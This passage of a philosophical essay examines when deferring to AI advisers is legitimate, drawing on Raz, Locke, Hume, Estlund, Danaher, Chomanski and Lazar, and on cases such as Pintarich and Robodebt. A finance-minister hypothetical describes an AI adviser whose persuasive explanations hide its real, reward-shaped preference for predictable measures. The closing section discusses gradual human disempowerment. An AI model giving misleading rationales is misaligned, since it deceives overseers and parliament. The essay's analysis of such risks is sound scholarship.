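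Suppose an adviser could predict with 90% accuracy whether people would be glad of their decision five years later. A woman deciding whether to stay in her marriage ought to take such a prediction seriously, but under Raz's independence condition she would still have a reason to decide for herself. Part of what makes a marriage valuable is that each partner chooses to be in it, and a husband might be hurt to learn that his wife had stayed because software recommended it. Placani objects that a person may have no way to compare the value of deciding for herself with the value of deciding well. This seems a real difficulty for Raz, although people face similar comparisons whenever they ignore good advice about love.

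She can reasonably defer on some parts of the decision. An adviser may know more than she does about housing, custody law and money. If her husband is violent, fear or manipulation may have distorted her sense of the danger, and she may be wise to trust someone else's. Earp and colleagues argue that how an AI system should behave depends on its role, such as friend, therapist or assistant. A therapist who simply told a client to divorce would usually be overstepping, while a friend might say it and expect an argument. A chat assistant can move between these roles within one conversation, so the user may not notice when it goes from helping her think to telling her what to do.

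### How can a person tell that the adviser is better?

Every defence of deference so far assumes that someone can tell when an adviser judges better. But people need some of the competence that deference may weaken in order to recognise good judgement, which creates a *bootstrapping problem*.

Raz held that people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions for legitimacy, since otherwise they follow it only by luck. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby asks whether Raz's theory also requires them to actually have a reliable belief that it does. If so, an officer who follows an excellent adviser out of habit has no justification for deferring, even if her decisions are usually right. Placani argues that a false belief in an authority's legitimacy can explain why a person obeyed but can't justify it.

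The comparison in the normal justification thesis makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, the adviser is right in 83% of its disagreements with the officer. If years of signing reduce her accuracy from 80% to 60%, the adviser will be right in 93% of them without having improved. Her deference would then have made further deference more reasonable. An office that asks each year only whether the adviser is better than its staff will find a stronger case for deferring each time, and may never notice that its staff are getting worse.

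Kant described something similar, in which guardians first keep people from walking alone and then show them how dangerous it would be to try. People who have never been allowed to use their own understanding are incapable of it at first, so their early failures seem to prove the guardians right. Kant thought they would learn to walk after a few falls. Staff in the benefits office should practice on closed cases, so that their mistakes don't affect claimants.

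Reflection isn't a complete safeguard either. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that the only final test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on all one's conscious states, now and in the future. Critics described a father who can't accept that his son has died in war. He could restore harmony in his mind by giving up everything that conflicts with believing his son is alive. Zagzebski replies that he must look for the most conscientious way to resolve the conflict. But an adviser that selects the evidence a person sees, and suggests how to interpret it, could leave even a conscientious person with little conflict to resolve.

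When people defer to an adviser on how to achieve a goal, they have fairly good ways to tell whether they should keep deferring, even if their own judgment weakens. Checking whether an adviser's forecasts came true takes less skill than making them, and people who can't check can rely on independent testers who can. This shifts some of the trust from the adviser to the testers, but the testers can keep their skills in practice while everyone else defers. A person or office can also decide, while still competent, what evidence would make them stop deferring.

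These methods help much less with questions about ends. No later event proves that a patient gave comfort the right weight, and a tester can't measure how well an adviser understands what someone's marriage means to her. Other people can question her and point out what she has overlooked, but she still has to judge whether they are right. If she has let an assistant settle such questions for years, she can check its advice only against her own sense of what matters, which she has rarely had to use.

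## Can people consent to hand decisions over?

People hand decisions to lawyers, trustees and members of parliament without proof that their judgement is better, and usually this is legitimate because the people handing over the decisions agreed to it. Consent might justify an AI adviser's authority in the same way, even if nobody could show that its judgement was better. But in the benefits office, nobody agreed to let the adviser decide. Anyone defending the arrangement by appeal to consent would have to infer that consent from something else the officers or claimants did, such as carrying on as usual.

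### What a valid delegation needs

Suppose a woman who is moving abroad authorises her brother to sell her flat. She owns it, and the law allows owners to sell through someone else. She understands that his signature will commit her to a sale. She has set a minimum price of £200,000 and a deadline of 30 June. He has to account to her for the money, and she can sue him if he keeps it. Until he sells, she can cancel his authority by letter.

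Each of these features matters. If she only rented the flat, her signature would give him no power to sell it, because nobody can transfer more power than he has, as John Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). If he had told her that the form was for the gas company, she would have signed it without agreeing to a sale. Without a minimum price, she could hardly complain that he had sold too cheaply, and if he didn't have to account for the money, she couldn't enforce her limits. A right to cancel would be worth little if cancelling cost more than the flat was worth.

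For a delegation to be valid, the delegator must therefore hold the power, be allowed to pass it on and know what she is granting. The delegation also needs limits, a delegate who can be held to account and a workable right to withdraw. An AI adviser can't be held to account the way a human delegate, such as a brother, can. It has no money to repay losses and a court can't punish it, so some person or organisation has to answer for it.

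The officers did not delegate their power to decide appeals by signing. An officer who signs because the adviser is usually right has still used her power to decide that appeal, even if carelessly. But each signature authorises only one decision, so even 1,000 signatures don't cover next month's appeals. Nobody asked whether the officers could pass their power on, and nobody set limits. Each step looked like a small change in procedure, so the staff didn't know they were giving up any power.

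Locke thought that early governments often began this way. People deferred to one good man until the chief rule had passed to him by tacit consent, with no safeguard except their confidence in him. His successors were "of another Stamp", and people did not feel secure until they had placed lawmaking in an assembly. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), gave a similar history of a chieftain who ruled more by persuasion than by command. At first he intervened only when a particular problem called for it, but this was useful, so he did it more often, and eventually people acquiesced out of habit.

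The benefits office could end up with a different kind of adviser without noticing. Its officers learned to trust one version, and the vendor can replace that version overnight while keeping the name.

### Does continued use count as consent?

Few people ever promise to obey their government, so Locke needed another sign of their consent. He held that people tacitly consent to a government's laws by enjoying any part of its territory, whether they own land there, lodge for a week or are "barely travelling freely on the highway". By analogy, someone who keeps using an AI adviser might tacitly accept its power over her decisions.

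On Locke's account, an obligation that comes only from enjoying something ends when the enjoyment does. A foreigner who lives quietly under a country's laws all his life must obey them, but he never becomes a member of that society without an express promise. By analogy, continued use of an AI adviser could commit a person while they use it, but it couldn't permanently transfer their authority to the adviser.

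Hume objected that even this much consent is usually imaginary. A person can consent tacitly only if he believes that the matter depends on his choice, and most people think they owe allegiance by birth. A poor peasant also can't freely choose to leave his country if he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

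Claimants in the benefits office are much like the man on the ship. They read in their letters that an officer decides, so they don't know there is anything to consent to. Even if they knew, they would have no other office to go to, and refusing would mean giving up their appeal and perhaps their income.

Hume's best case of tacit consent was a foreigner who knows a country's ruler and laws before settling there. A customer who picks a cheap insurer that openly lets AI decide claims, when other insurers offer human decisions, is in roughly this position. So is a new officer who hears at her interview that staff normally approve the AI adviser's recommendations. But she can consent only to her own working conditions, not on behalf of the claimants.

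Many users of AI advisers are somewhere between the foreigner and the man on the ship, because they could leave but would lose something by doing so. Suppose a woman's financial assistant costs her £300 a year in poor advice, and learning to manage her own accounts again would take time she values at £1,000. If she expects to need the accounts for only three more years, it makes sense for her to stay, since she will lose £900 rather than £1,000. We can infer from her staying that she thinks leaving would be worse, but not that she approves of the arrangement.

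A benefits office will put up with any loss from its AI adviser that is smaller than the cost of dropping it. If dropping the adviser in the first month would cost £20,000, a decision to keep it is fairly good evidence that managers are content. If retraining officers and clearing the backlog would later cost £2 million, managers might keep the adviser even if they thought it was doing £1 million of harm. Continued use therefore becomes weaker evidence of consent as dependence grows.

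Consent to an arrangement can still be valid when the arrangement is hard to leave. A couple who take out a 25-year mortgage can't leave it cheaply, but they know this when they sign. Their consent would be much more doubtful if the cost of leaving grew afterwards without anyone telling them, especially if the lender caused the increase and profited from it.

Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thought it so rare that there must be others, so a government could have authority without it. The benefits office could likewise defend its use of the adviser by pointing to the adviser's results, as Raz's argument about authority allows. That defence would need evidence that the adviser decides well, and claimants' silence would not strengthen it.

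### Powers that people cannot give away

Some philosophers hold that people can't give away certain powers, even when they understand exactly what they are doing. Mill's example in *On Liberty* was a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill argued that we normally respect a person's choices about his own life for the sake of his freedom, but selling himself would end that freedom, so the usual reason for respecting his choice doesn't apply.

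Few users of AI come close to this. Even a person who asks an assistant about everything can stop tomorrow, at least in principle. But Mill thought his reasoning applied well beyond slavery. He thought people should probably have some freedom to withdraw from any agreement that isn't about money. A contract that bound someone to follow an assistant's advice about her marriage for ten years would fail by that standard, however good the advice.

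Rousseau made a related argument about whole peoples in *The Social Contract* (1762), where he held that power can be transmitted but will cannot. A people can want what a certain man wants today, but it can't commit itself to wanting whatever he wants tomorrow. If it simply promises to obey, it stops being a people and acquires a master. (He did accept silence as a sign of consent to a ruler's commands, provided that the people were free to oppose them.)

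On this view, a parliament could read an AI system's proposed benefit rules and adopt them, but it could not adopt in advance whatever rules the system proposes each year. Parliaments already do something similar when they link pensions to future inflation figures. But members of parliament know what those figures measure and why pensions should follow them. They would know much less about what they had agreed to if they adopted an AI system's future proposals.

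Locke argued that a legislature can't transfer lawmaking to anyone else, because the people granted it only the power "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Taken strictly, this would rule out much of modern government, in which ministers and agencies write detailed rules under powers that legislatures gave them. A narrower and more plausible version is that someone who holds a power on other people's behalf can pass on only what their grant allows. For example, the law made benefits officers responsible for deciding appeals, but gave them no power to choose somebody else to do it.

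A simple rule that delegation must be open to withdrawal is hard to apply to people who bind themselves for good reasons, because an easy way out would defeat their purpose. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. Gamblers ask casinos to refuse them entry for a year. Parliaments give central banks control of interest rates partly because politicians expect to be tempted to cut them before elections.

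These examples show that a right to withdraw need not be immediate. But each arrangement covers a narrow subject and leaves a way out. The crew untied Ulysses, the casino ban expires, and a parliament can repeal its central bank law. The people involved also knew which temptation they were guarding against. A benefits office could bind itself for similar reasons. For instance, it could require managers to give three months' notice before changing the adviser's settings, so that they can't make it harsher whenever the budget is tight. An office that can't withdraw because its staff have forgotten how to decide appeals has not bound itself in this sense, since nobody chose that result.

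### Acting in a minister's name

British law has long allowed officials to make decisions that a statute gives to a minister, and it counts those decisions as the minister's own. This rule, the *Carltona* principle, is named after a 1943 case in which an assistant secretary at a ministry had ordered the requisition of a factory. In the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), Lord Kerr quoted the original reasoning that no minister could attend to all of their many functions, and that "public business could not be carried on" if they had to. Another reason for the rule is that ministers remain responsible to Parliament for what their officials do.

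The *Adams* case tested the limits of this principle. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, the Northern Irish republican, without trial. The legislation applied where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case. The court ruled the detention unlawful and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape, as Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020) reports. Lord Kerr thought that the seriousness of a decision's consequences helps determine whether a minister must make it personally. The ruling was controversial, and Parliament passed provisions in 2023 to reverse it retrospectively, according to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*.

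Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned government lawyers in *AI and Public Law* (2025) not to assume that the Carltona principle covers software. He added that a statutory power to delegate to a person may not include a power to delegate to a machine. The Carltona principle rests on practical need and on accountability to Parliament. An office with more appeals than its staff can read has the same practical need for help that ministers had in 1943. But an AI adviser, unlike an official, is not part of a chain of people who answer to Parliament, unless somebody accepts responsibility for it.

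Sales saw less difficulty where a person actively decides with AI as an aid. This could be lawful if the person has meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. A signature alone would not be enough, just as token human involvement is not enough under Article 22. The benefits officers have the authority, but after some years many lack the competence, and they see only one page out of eighty.

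Relying on a summary is not unlawful in itself. Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, discusses an Australian minister who refused to restore the visa of an American, Joseph McQueen. Officials had given the minister a 13-page summary, 213 pages of attachments and draft reasons for refusing. About 30 hours later, he signed at the "sign here" stickers, and the department received a photograph of the signed page, taken on somebody's lap in a car. The trial judge said that officials may properly brief a minister, but that the minister may not leave the deliberation to them. The judge found that the minister had done more than rubber-stamp the advice, but had still failed to consider McQueen's arguments properly.

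On final appeal, Australia's High Court considered only whether the minister could rely on a summary. It held that he could, provided the summary was accurate and included all the material facts. A one-page summary that omits three of a claimant's five grounds of appeal would probably fail this test, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Boughey also argues that the rule assumes expert, impartial public servants, whose collective knowledge the law treats as the minister's own. It isn't obvious that a court should treat a vendor's model the same way.

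### Public power in private hands

A public office that follows a vendor's software may also be giving public power to a private company. American constitutional law has separate limits on delegating to government agencies and to private bodies. Congress can give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the US Supreme Court (2025) counted only two statutes that had ever failed this test, both in 1935. One let the president approve codes of conduct for whole industries with almost no standards to apply. The Court has upheld much vaguer limits than a minimum price for a flat, including instructions to regulate in the "public interest", when the rest of the statute made clear what this meant.

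Courts have been warier of private delegates, who may have interests of their own. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working hours and wages for their competitors. The 2025 case also involved a private non-profit company, which helped the Federal Communications Commission work out how much telecommunications firms must pay to support services for rural and poor customers. The court upheld this arrangement because the company only advised the commission, which kept the final decision.

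This reasoning is sensible if the agency really reviews the advice. But a court that looked only at who had the final say would also clear an agency that approved every vendor recommendation. The European court in the SCHUFA case looked at what happened in practice, which is a better way to tell whether a private adviser holds public power.

### Can an office decide without anyone thinking?

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an official typed details into a template, and a computer system produced a letter that went out before the official had read it. The letter offered to accept about A$839,000, including interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January. Pintarich borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never decided to cancel the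 interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The official had caused the letter to go out but had reached no conclusion about the interest, so he had made no decision about it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

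The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the law's idea of a decision had to change now that computers make so many of them, and objected that an agency should not be able to disown a letter by citing what its official had been thinking. The other two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, because automated and human decisions increasingly depend on each other.

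The majority's test could hurt the people it seems to protect. Under the test, an officer who hasn't thought about an appeal would not have decided it, which seems useful against rubber-stamping. But a claimant might win her appeal, spend the money, and then learn that no decision had been made because no officer had considered her file. Kerr's approach is safer for her because a court could treat the letter as a decision and ask separately whether the office had the power to make it in that way.

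It's also unclear whether the benefits officers would fail the majority's test. The tax official never meant to cancel the interest, but an officer who signs a recommendation to grant a claim does mean to grant it, even if she hasn't read the file.

### Robodebt

An automated system can also make decisions that nobody has the authority to make. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual tax records. Where the two didn't match, it often averaged the annual income over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefit that the averages suggested was too high. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000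 of income.

Entitlement depended on what people had earned in each fortnight. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based only on averages was not valid. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In a 2023 speech, *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court of Australia gave Robodebt as an example of the risks of automated decisions that lack a lawful basis.

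Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, and the main legal fault lay in the instructions people gave it. Having an official sign every demand would not have fixed this, because no official had the power to raise a debt from averages alone. But an official might have refused to sign. Boughey notes a royal commission's finding that public servants' failure to give frank advice had helped the scheme start and continue.

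### What an explicit grant would contain

The benefits office meets none of the conditions for a valid delegation to its adviser. It could meet them only if the legislature acted first, because the officers can't pass their power on. Australia's Business Names Registration Act is a precedent. As Kerr pointed out in *Pintarich*, it allows a computer program's decisions to stand as the agency's own.

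| Condition | Benefits office after some years | What the grant would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Power to delegate | The law gives the decision to officers | A statute that lets the adviser settle listed kinds of appeal in the office's name |
| Knowledge | Nobody noticed a transfer | Tested error rates for each kind of appeal, published beforehand |
| Limits | None | Appeals over less than £500, with no hardship claims, and only the tested version |
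| Answerability | Officers take the blame | A named director who answers for errors, and compensation from the office |
| Withdrawal | Legal but impractical | An expiry date, and enough trained officers to take the work back |

The £500 limit is only an illustration, but there is a legal reason for excluding hardship claims. Sales suggested that full automation may be unlawful where a decision-maker has to use discretion case by case, because someone may always have circumstances that the system's designers did not expect. The restriction to a tested version addresses Locke's worry about successors. If the vendor wanted to replace the model, the office would have to test and approve the new one, as it would a new member of staff.

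The main expense would be keeping enough officers who can still decide an appeal from the raw documents. At 80 minutes a file, the office would need at least nine of them to take back 1,000 appeals a month. With fewer, the legislature could still let the grant expire, but the office would immediately have to ask for it back because it couldn't decide all the appeals itself.

The adviser already has most of the real power, though this is concealed in the letters claimants receive. An explicit grant of this kind would also give it more formal power, since officers would no longer sign the appeals it settled, and some people would prefer to leave things as they are for that reason. But claimants could then learn from their letters that an AI system had decided their appeal, who was responsible for it and how to ask for an officer instead. They still wouldn't have consented individually, but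 they would have consented indirectly, as citizens do to most laws, through representatives whom they can replace at the next election.

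## Is government by AI advice legitimate if citizens cannot follow the reasoning?

Even if a legislature openly let an AI adviser settle small appeals, a claimant who lost might find that nobody could tell her why. Some philosophers think this could make the decision illegitimate, however accurate the adviser is. A decision-maker has *legitimacy* if it has the right to make binding decisions for others, and much of the dispute is about whether knowing best can give it that right.

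### Knowing best and having the right to rule

Nobody would settle a life-or-death medical question by a vote, so it can seem odd to settle political questions that way. The philosopher David Estlund calls the alternative, rule by those who know best, *epistocracy*. In 1993 Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, set out the case for it as three claims:

1. Claims about what a government ought to do are often true or false.
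2. A few people know these truths significantly better than others.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power.

Defenders of democracy often deny the first claim, that there are political truths, or the second, that some people know them better than others. Estlund advises against denying either. Anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust already accepts one political truth, and hardly anyone believes that all citizens judge such matters equally well. In 1993 he attacked a further, unstated claim, that people can tell who the knowers are. He wrote that no knower "is knowable enough to be accepted by all reasonable citizens".

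In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls it the *expert/boss fallacy* to conclude that expertise gives someone authority over others: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's skill. Most citizens have never consented to their government, and its expertise can't make up for the missing consent.

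Estlund holds that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. Crazy and vicious views, such as the view that one race should rule the others, don't qualify, but a mistaken view can. Even if the pope really did know God's will, a government couldn't justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund raised the same objection to giving economists more votes, since some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best. A reasonable citizen could likewise look at an AI adviser's excellent test results and doubt that the tests measured the right things.

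Estlund still thinks accuracy matters. If only fairness mattered, a government could choose between two policies by flipping a coin, which is perfectly fair and much cheaper than an election. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer must not free a properly convicted prisoner just because she thinks he is innocent. The verdict binds her partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth, but it binds her even if this verdict is wrong. Democratic laws bind people in a similar way. Other procedures may be more accurate, but Estlund wants the most accurate one that is acceptable to all qualified points of view.

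The economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". According to Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he also thought that Estlund's test came very close to a circular defence of democracy. Mulligan argues in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that Estlund's objections would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. This problem is serious because reasonable people doubt majorities too. Estlund answers that refusing consent to a decent jury system or a decent democracy would be morally wrong, and that people who wrongly refuse are still subject to its authority. His answer is only as convincing as his claim that refusing would be wrong.

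Jason Brennan, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, accepts that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone. He instead defends epistocracy roughly on the grounds that incompetent people should not have power over others. But even if this justifies taking power from bad decision-makers, it doesn't show that an AI adviser should get that power.

### Danaher's argument about opacity

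*The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the legal philosopher John Danaher, builds on Estlund's work. Danaher takes the term *algocracy* from sociology and uses it to mean government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. Officials may still approve every decision, as they do in the benefits office.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure mattered, a respectful process could justify a plainly disastrous decision. His argument is short:

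1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. This reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. Workers know that the purpose is to save space, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route. He fears that a government could likewise start with simple systems, adopt each one for good reasons, and end up with a process for making public decisions that nobody can follow unaided.

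Danaher says that when a tax system picks out likely evaders, citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just know what it does. They don't need to understand every technical detail. He sees three obstacles to this scrutiny: companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that no person wrote, and each new program runs on top of many others.

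An AI adviser can now write a fluent explanation of every recommendation, which most systems could not do in 2016. If those explanations were true, they would considerably weaken the second step of the argument.

### Why resisting and adapting are both difficult

Some critics want governments to stop using such systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because the technology is everywhere and people barely notice it. More importantly, he doubts that it would be right. When an understaffed tax office misses evasion, the government has less money for public services, and software can find patterns in financial records that the staff would overlook. Danaher also discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. He doesn't fully endorse it, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful design might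 reduce them. A government that gave up these systems could therefore lose some fairness as well as accuracy.

He then considers four ways of keeping the systems while helping people to understand them.

| Proposal | Danaher's main doubt |
|---|---|
| People review the system's decisions | Reviewers may not understand the system, or may depend on a few experts who do |
| Drugs or implants improve citizens' thinking | Even the most able human couldn't follow a process that involves billions of data points |
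| Citizens record officials, as officials record them | A recording doesn't explain a decision that software shaped |
| Every citizen has a personal AI assistant | Citizens would depend on whoever built it, and might simply defer to it |

The doubt about experts matters because, if only a small group can explain the system to courts and voters, that group gains much of the power that Estlund didn't want to give to those who know best.

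Danaher's fourth proposal is no longer speculative, since a claimant can give her refusal letter to a chat assistant and ask whether it applies the rules correctly. This could help her, but the assistant has access only to the letter, not to the system behind it. If the assistant and the system come from the same vendor, they may make the same mistakes. Danaher also took a warning from chess, where strong players in the human–computer teams of the time could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. Those teams produced better moves without giving the human a better understanding of the game.

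He ends by suggesting that some combination of review and enhancement is the most viable answer, but he isn't confident it would arrive in time.

### Human experts are hard to follow too

Few citizens could check a central bank's inflation model, and most people don't think this makes interest rates illegitimate. Danaher replies that deference to human experts is a compromise we should probably give up if we could, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This is a fair warning, but if the present compromise is good enough, an AI adviser that citizens understand about as well as they understand the central bank should be good enough too.

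In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) examines this comparison between AI and real human government. He first proposes a weaker version of Danaher's requirement, in which a lack of understanding is some reason to think a decision less legitimate but doesn't make it illegitimate outright.

Even the weaker version is demanding. Chomanski imagines a city that must consult the public before it changes a law, and invites everyone to a meeting that people can reach only by helicopter. A government does something similar if it says anyone could understand its software after enough expensive training. Poor people can least afford the training, and may be the people the software makes decisions about. Most other voters have little reason to learn, because one vote is unlikely to change anything. This is probably why participation didn't increase when some cities offered residents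 mapping software so they could help with planning.

Chomanski then turns to the people in charge, using the example of Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases. Ideally she would weigh the evidence carefully and explain her verdicts accurately, but in fact she is harsher when she is hungry and wants to please the nobles. Suppose she consults a sage who never gives reasons, and trustworthy auditors find that the advice makes her more accurate. This seems an improvement, as it would if she became more accurate through experience, even if she could no longer explain some of her verdicts. Suppose the auditors then find that the sage alone is more accurate than the two together, so Oona defers whenever they disagree. Chomanski argues that if we accept her unexplained skill, we should also accept her deference, because the verdicts are equally accurate and equally unexplained.

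Chomanski adds that human explanations are often unreliable. In one study he cites, judges said they weighed many factors in bail decisions, such as a defendant's ties to the community, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If citizens seldom get the real reasons from human officials, they lose less when an opaque system takes over. He concludes that we should judge such systems mainly by whether they improve results.

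The last step in Oona's story is weaker than it looks. Oona has the right to judge, and she still makes the decision when she relies on her own skill, but when she always defers, the decision passes to the sage, who was never given that right. The story also depends on auditors who can tell which verdicts were correct. A defendant either did or didn't commit the crime, but auditors would find it much harder to say whether a country taxed the right people.

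Unreliable human explanations are still useful. An appeal court can ask whether a judge's stated reasons are lawful and fit the evidence, even if the judge actually decided for other reasons.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, raises a different objection to Danaher, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. For instance, a minister who can't say why she cut a grant may fail in her duty to answer to parliament. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so critics need another argument to show that rule by algorithm is illegitimate.

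The first half of this is helpful because it directs attention to the particular duty that someone has breached. The second half matters less for systems that only advise, because even if the adviser owes the public nothing, the minister who signs its recommendations and the government that bought it still have duties to the public.

### What power is for, how it is used and who holds it

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a clearer way to sort these disagreements. For any power that some people have over others, Lazar asks what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. The first question is whether the power serves good ends. The second is whether it is limited and follows consistent rules, and whether people can challenge decisions and remove those who abuse their position. The third is whether those in charge have the right to be.

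A good answer to the first question doesn't settle the others, because some objections to power apply whatever its purpose. Power exposes people to interference, places some above others, and can prevent a community from shaping its own life. Even a kind and wise dictator does all of this. Good results might sometimes outweigh these objections without removing them.

Lazar's example is the smartphone apps that warned people of contact with someone who had COVID-19. Apple and Google controlled the technology the apps needed, and chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support contact tracing by health workers. This may have been the right balance, but Lazar argues that public health authorities in democracies, not two companies, should have made the decision.

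On this view, explanations matter because citizens need to tell whether the people who govern them are doing so properly. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. When one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident cannot know whether the order is genuine. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

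This asks for less than Danaher's argument might suggest. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar people alike and who answers for it. She doesn't need to know how its billions of internal numbers produce a result, and an explanation of the whole system can sometimes replace one for each decision. (It also answers Chomanski's point about judges, since an institution can supply this information without knowing anyone's private motives.)

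One objection is that most patients would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar replies that medicine has features that government often lacks. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. But if a judge detains a man because a system predicts that he will reoffend, nobody learns what he would have done if released.

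How a government makes decisions also includes whether anyone inside it can object. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials with different views arguing with one another, and that the American founders assumed they would. If nobody disputes an AI adviser's recommendations, some of that disagreement is lost.

### A finance minister who always agrees

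Suppose an elected finance minister uses an AI adviser to prepare her budget. The adviser's revenue forecasts are wrong by 1% on average, while her officials' were wrong by 4%. It recommends 40 measures, and she adopts them all, as she did last year. Parliament then debates the budget and passes it.

In the first version of the case, the adviser explains itself well. It recommends ending a tax break for company cars because the break costs £600 million a year and mostly benefits high earners. When officials rerun the adviser with figures in which low earners benefit most, it no longer recommends ending the break, so the explanation seems to be true. The minister publishes the explanations and the tests.

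Danaher's demand for understanding is largely met here. His demand for participation is met only if objections can change something. If rural voters complain about a fuel tax and the minister always waits to see whether the adviser changes its advice, they are really petitioning the adviser. Estlund could accept the budget because parliament passed it, but not because of the adviser's expertise. If the minister told parliament to skip the debate because the forecasts were so good, she would commit the expert/boss fallacy.

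Lazar's "who" question is the hardest to answer. Suppose the vendor updates the adviser to give more weight to growth and less to inequality. The adviser's explanations openly state the change, and the minister adopts the new recommendations as usual. The vendor has then changed the country's economic priorities, though voters chose the minister and not the vendor. Honest explanations let parliament notice the change and object, but they don't give the vendor the right to make it.

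In the second version, the explanations are just as persuasive but don't give the real reasons. The developers rewarded the adviser for accurate forecasts, and it has come to prefer measures whose effects are easy to predict. Suppose that half of 200 defensible measures, such as spending on research or preventive health care, have effects that are hard to predict. If predictability made no difference, a budget of 40 measures would include about 20 of these, but the adviser's budget includes two. For every measure, the adviser writes a good argument about value for money, and its forecasts become even more accurate.

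The minister has a real reason to adopt each measure that her officials confirm is good value, because an argument can be sound whatever led someone to produce it. But their checks don't show why the budget contains these 40 measures rather than 40 others. The budget neglects research because research is hard to forecast, and nobody decided that it should do so.

Chomanski could point out that human ministers also hide their reasons. A minister might favour towns where her party needs votes and claim that the reason is growth. But journalists and rivals know to look for that, while few people would think to check for an AI adviser's preference for predictable measures. Auditors who checked only the forecasts would rate this adviser higher than an honest one.

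The other positions count more clearly against the second version. On Estlund's view, debate is part of what makes parliament's decisions better than a coin flip, but here parliament debated reasons that had no effect on the choice. In Volkov's terms, the minister has probably failed, without knowing it, in a duty to give parliament a true account. For Lazar, an explanation must give people a justified understanding, not just the feeling that they understand. In one way this case is worse than the unexplained system that worried Danaher, because people who know they don't understand a system have a reason to be careful.

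Officials could discover the problem by rerunning the adviser with changed figures, as in the first version. They would also need to look for patterns across the whole budget, since the explanation of each measure might pass when checked on its own. Few citizens could do this, and Danaher might object that the testers are just another elite. But testers who only publish what they find have much less power than an adviser whose every recommendation becomes policy. Parliament could also let the opposition appoint its own team, which would have a strong motive to find what the minister's team had missed.

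## Could the handover become permanent, and what would keep it reversible?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the handover as permanent once people have no realistic way to reverse it, which could happen without any disaster and while people are still prosperous. People can hand over a great many decisions and still recover them, as long as they keep effective rights to decide, something to replace the system with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, if testers discover that a finance minister's AI adviser neglects research, that helps only if the minister can still draw up a budget without the adviser.

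### From one office to a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity as a whole could lose its influence in this way, even if no AI system seeks power. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
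3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
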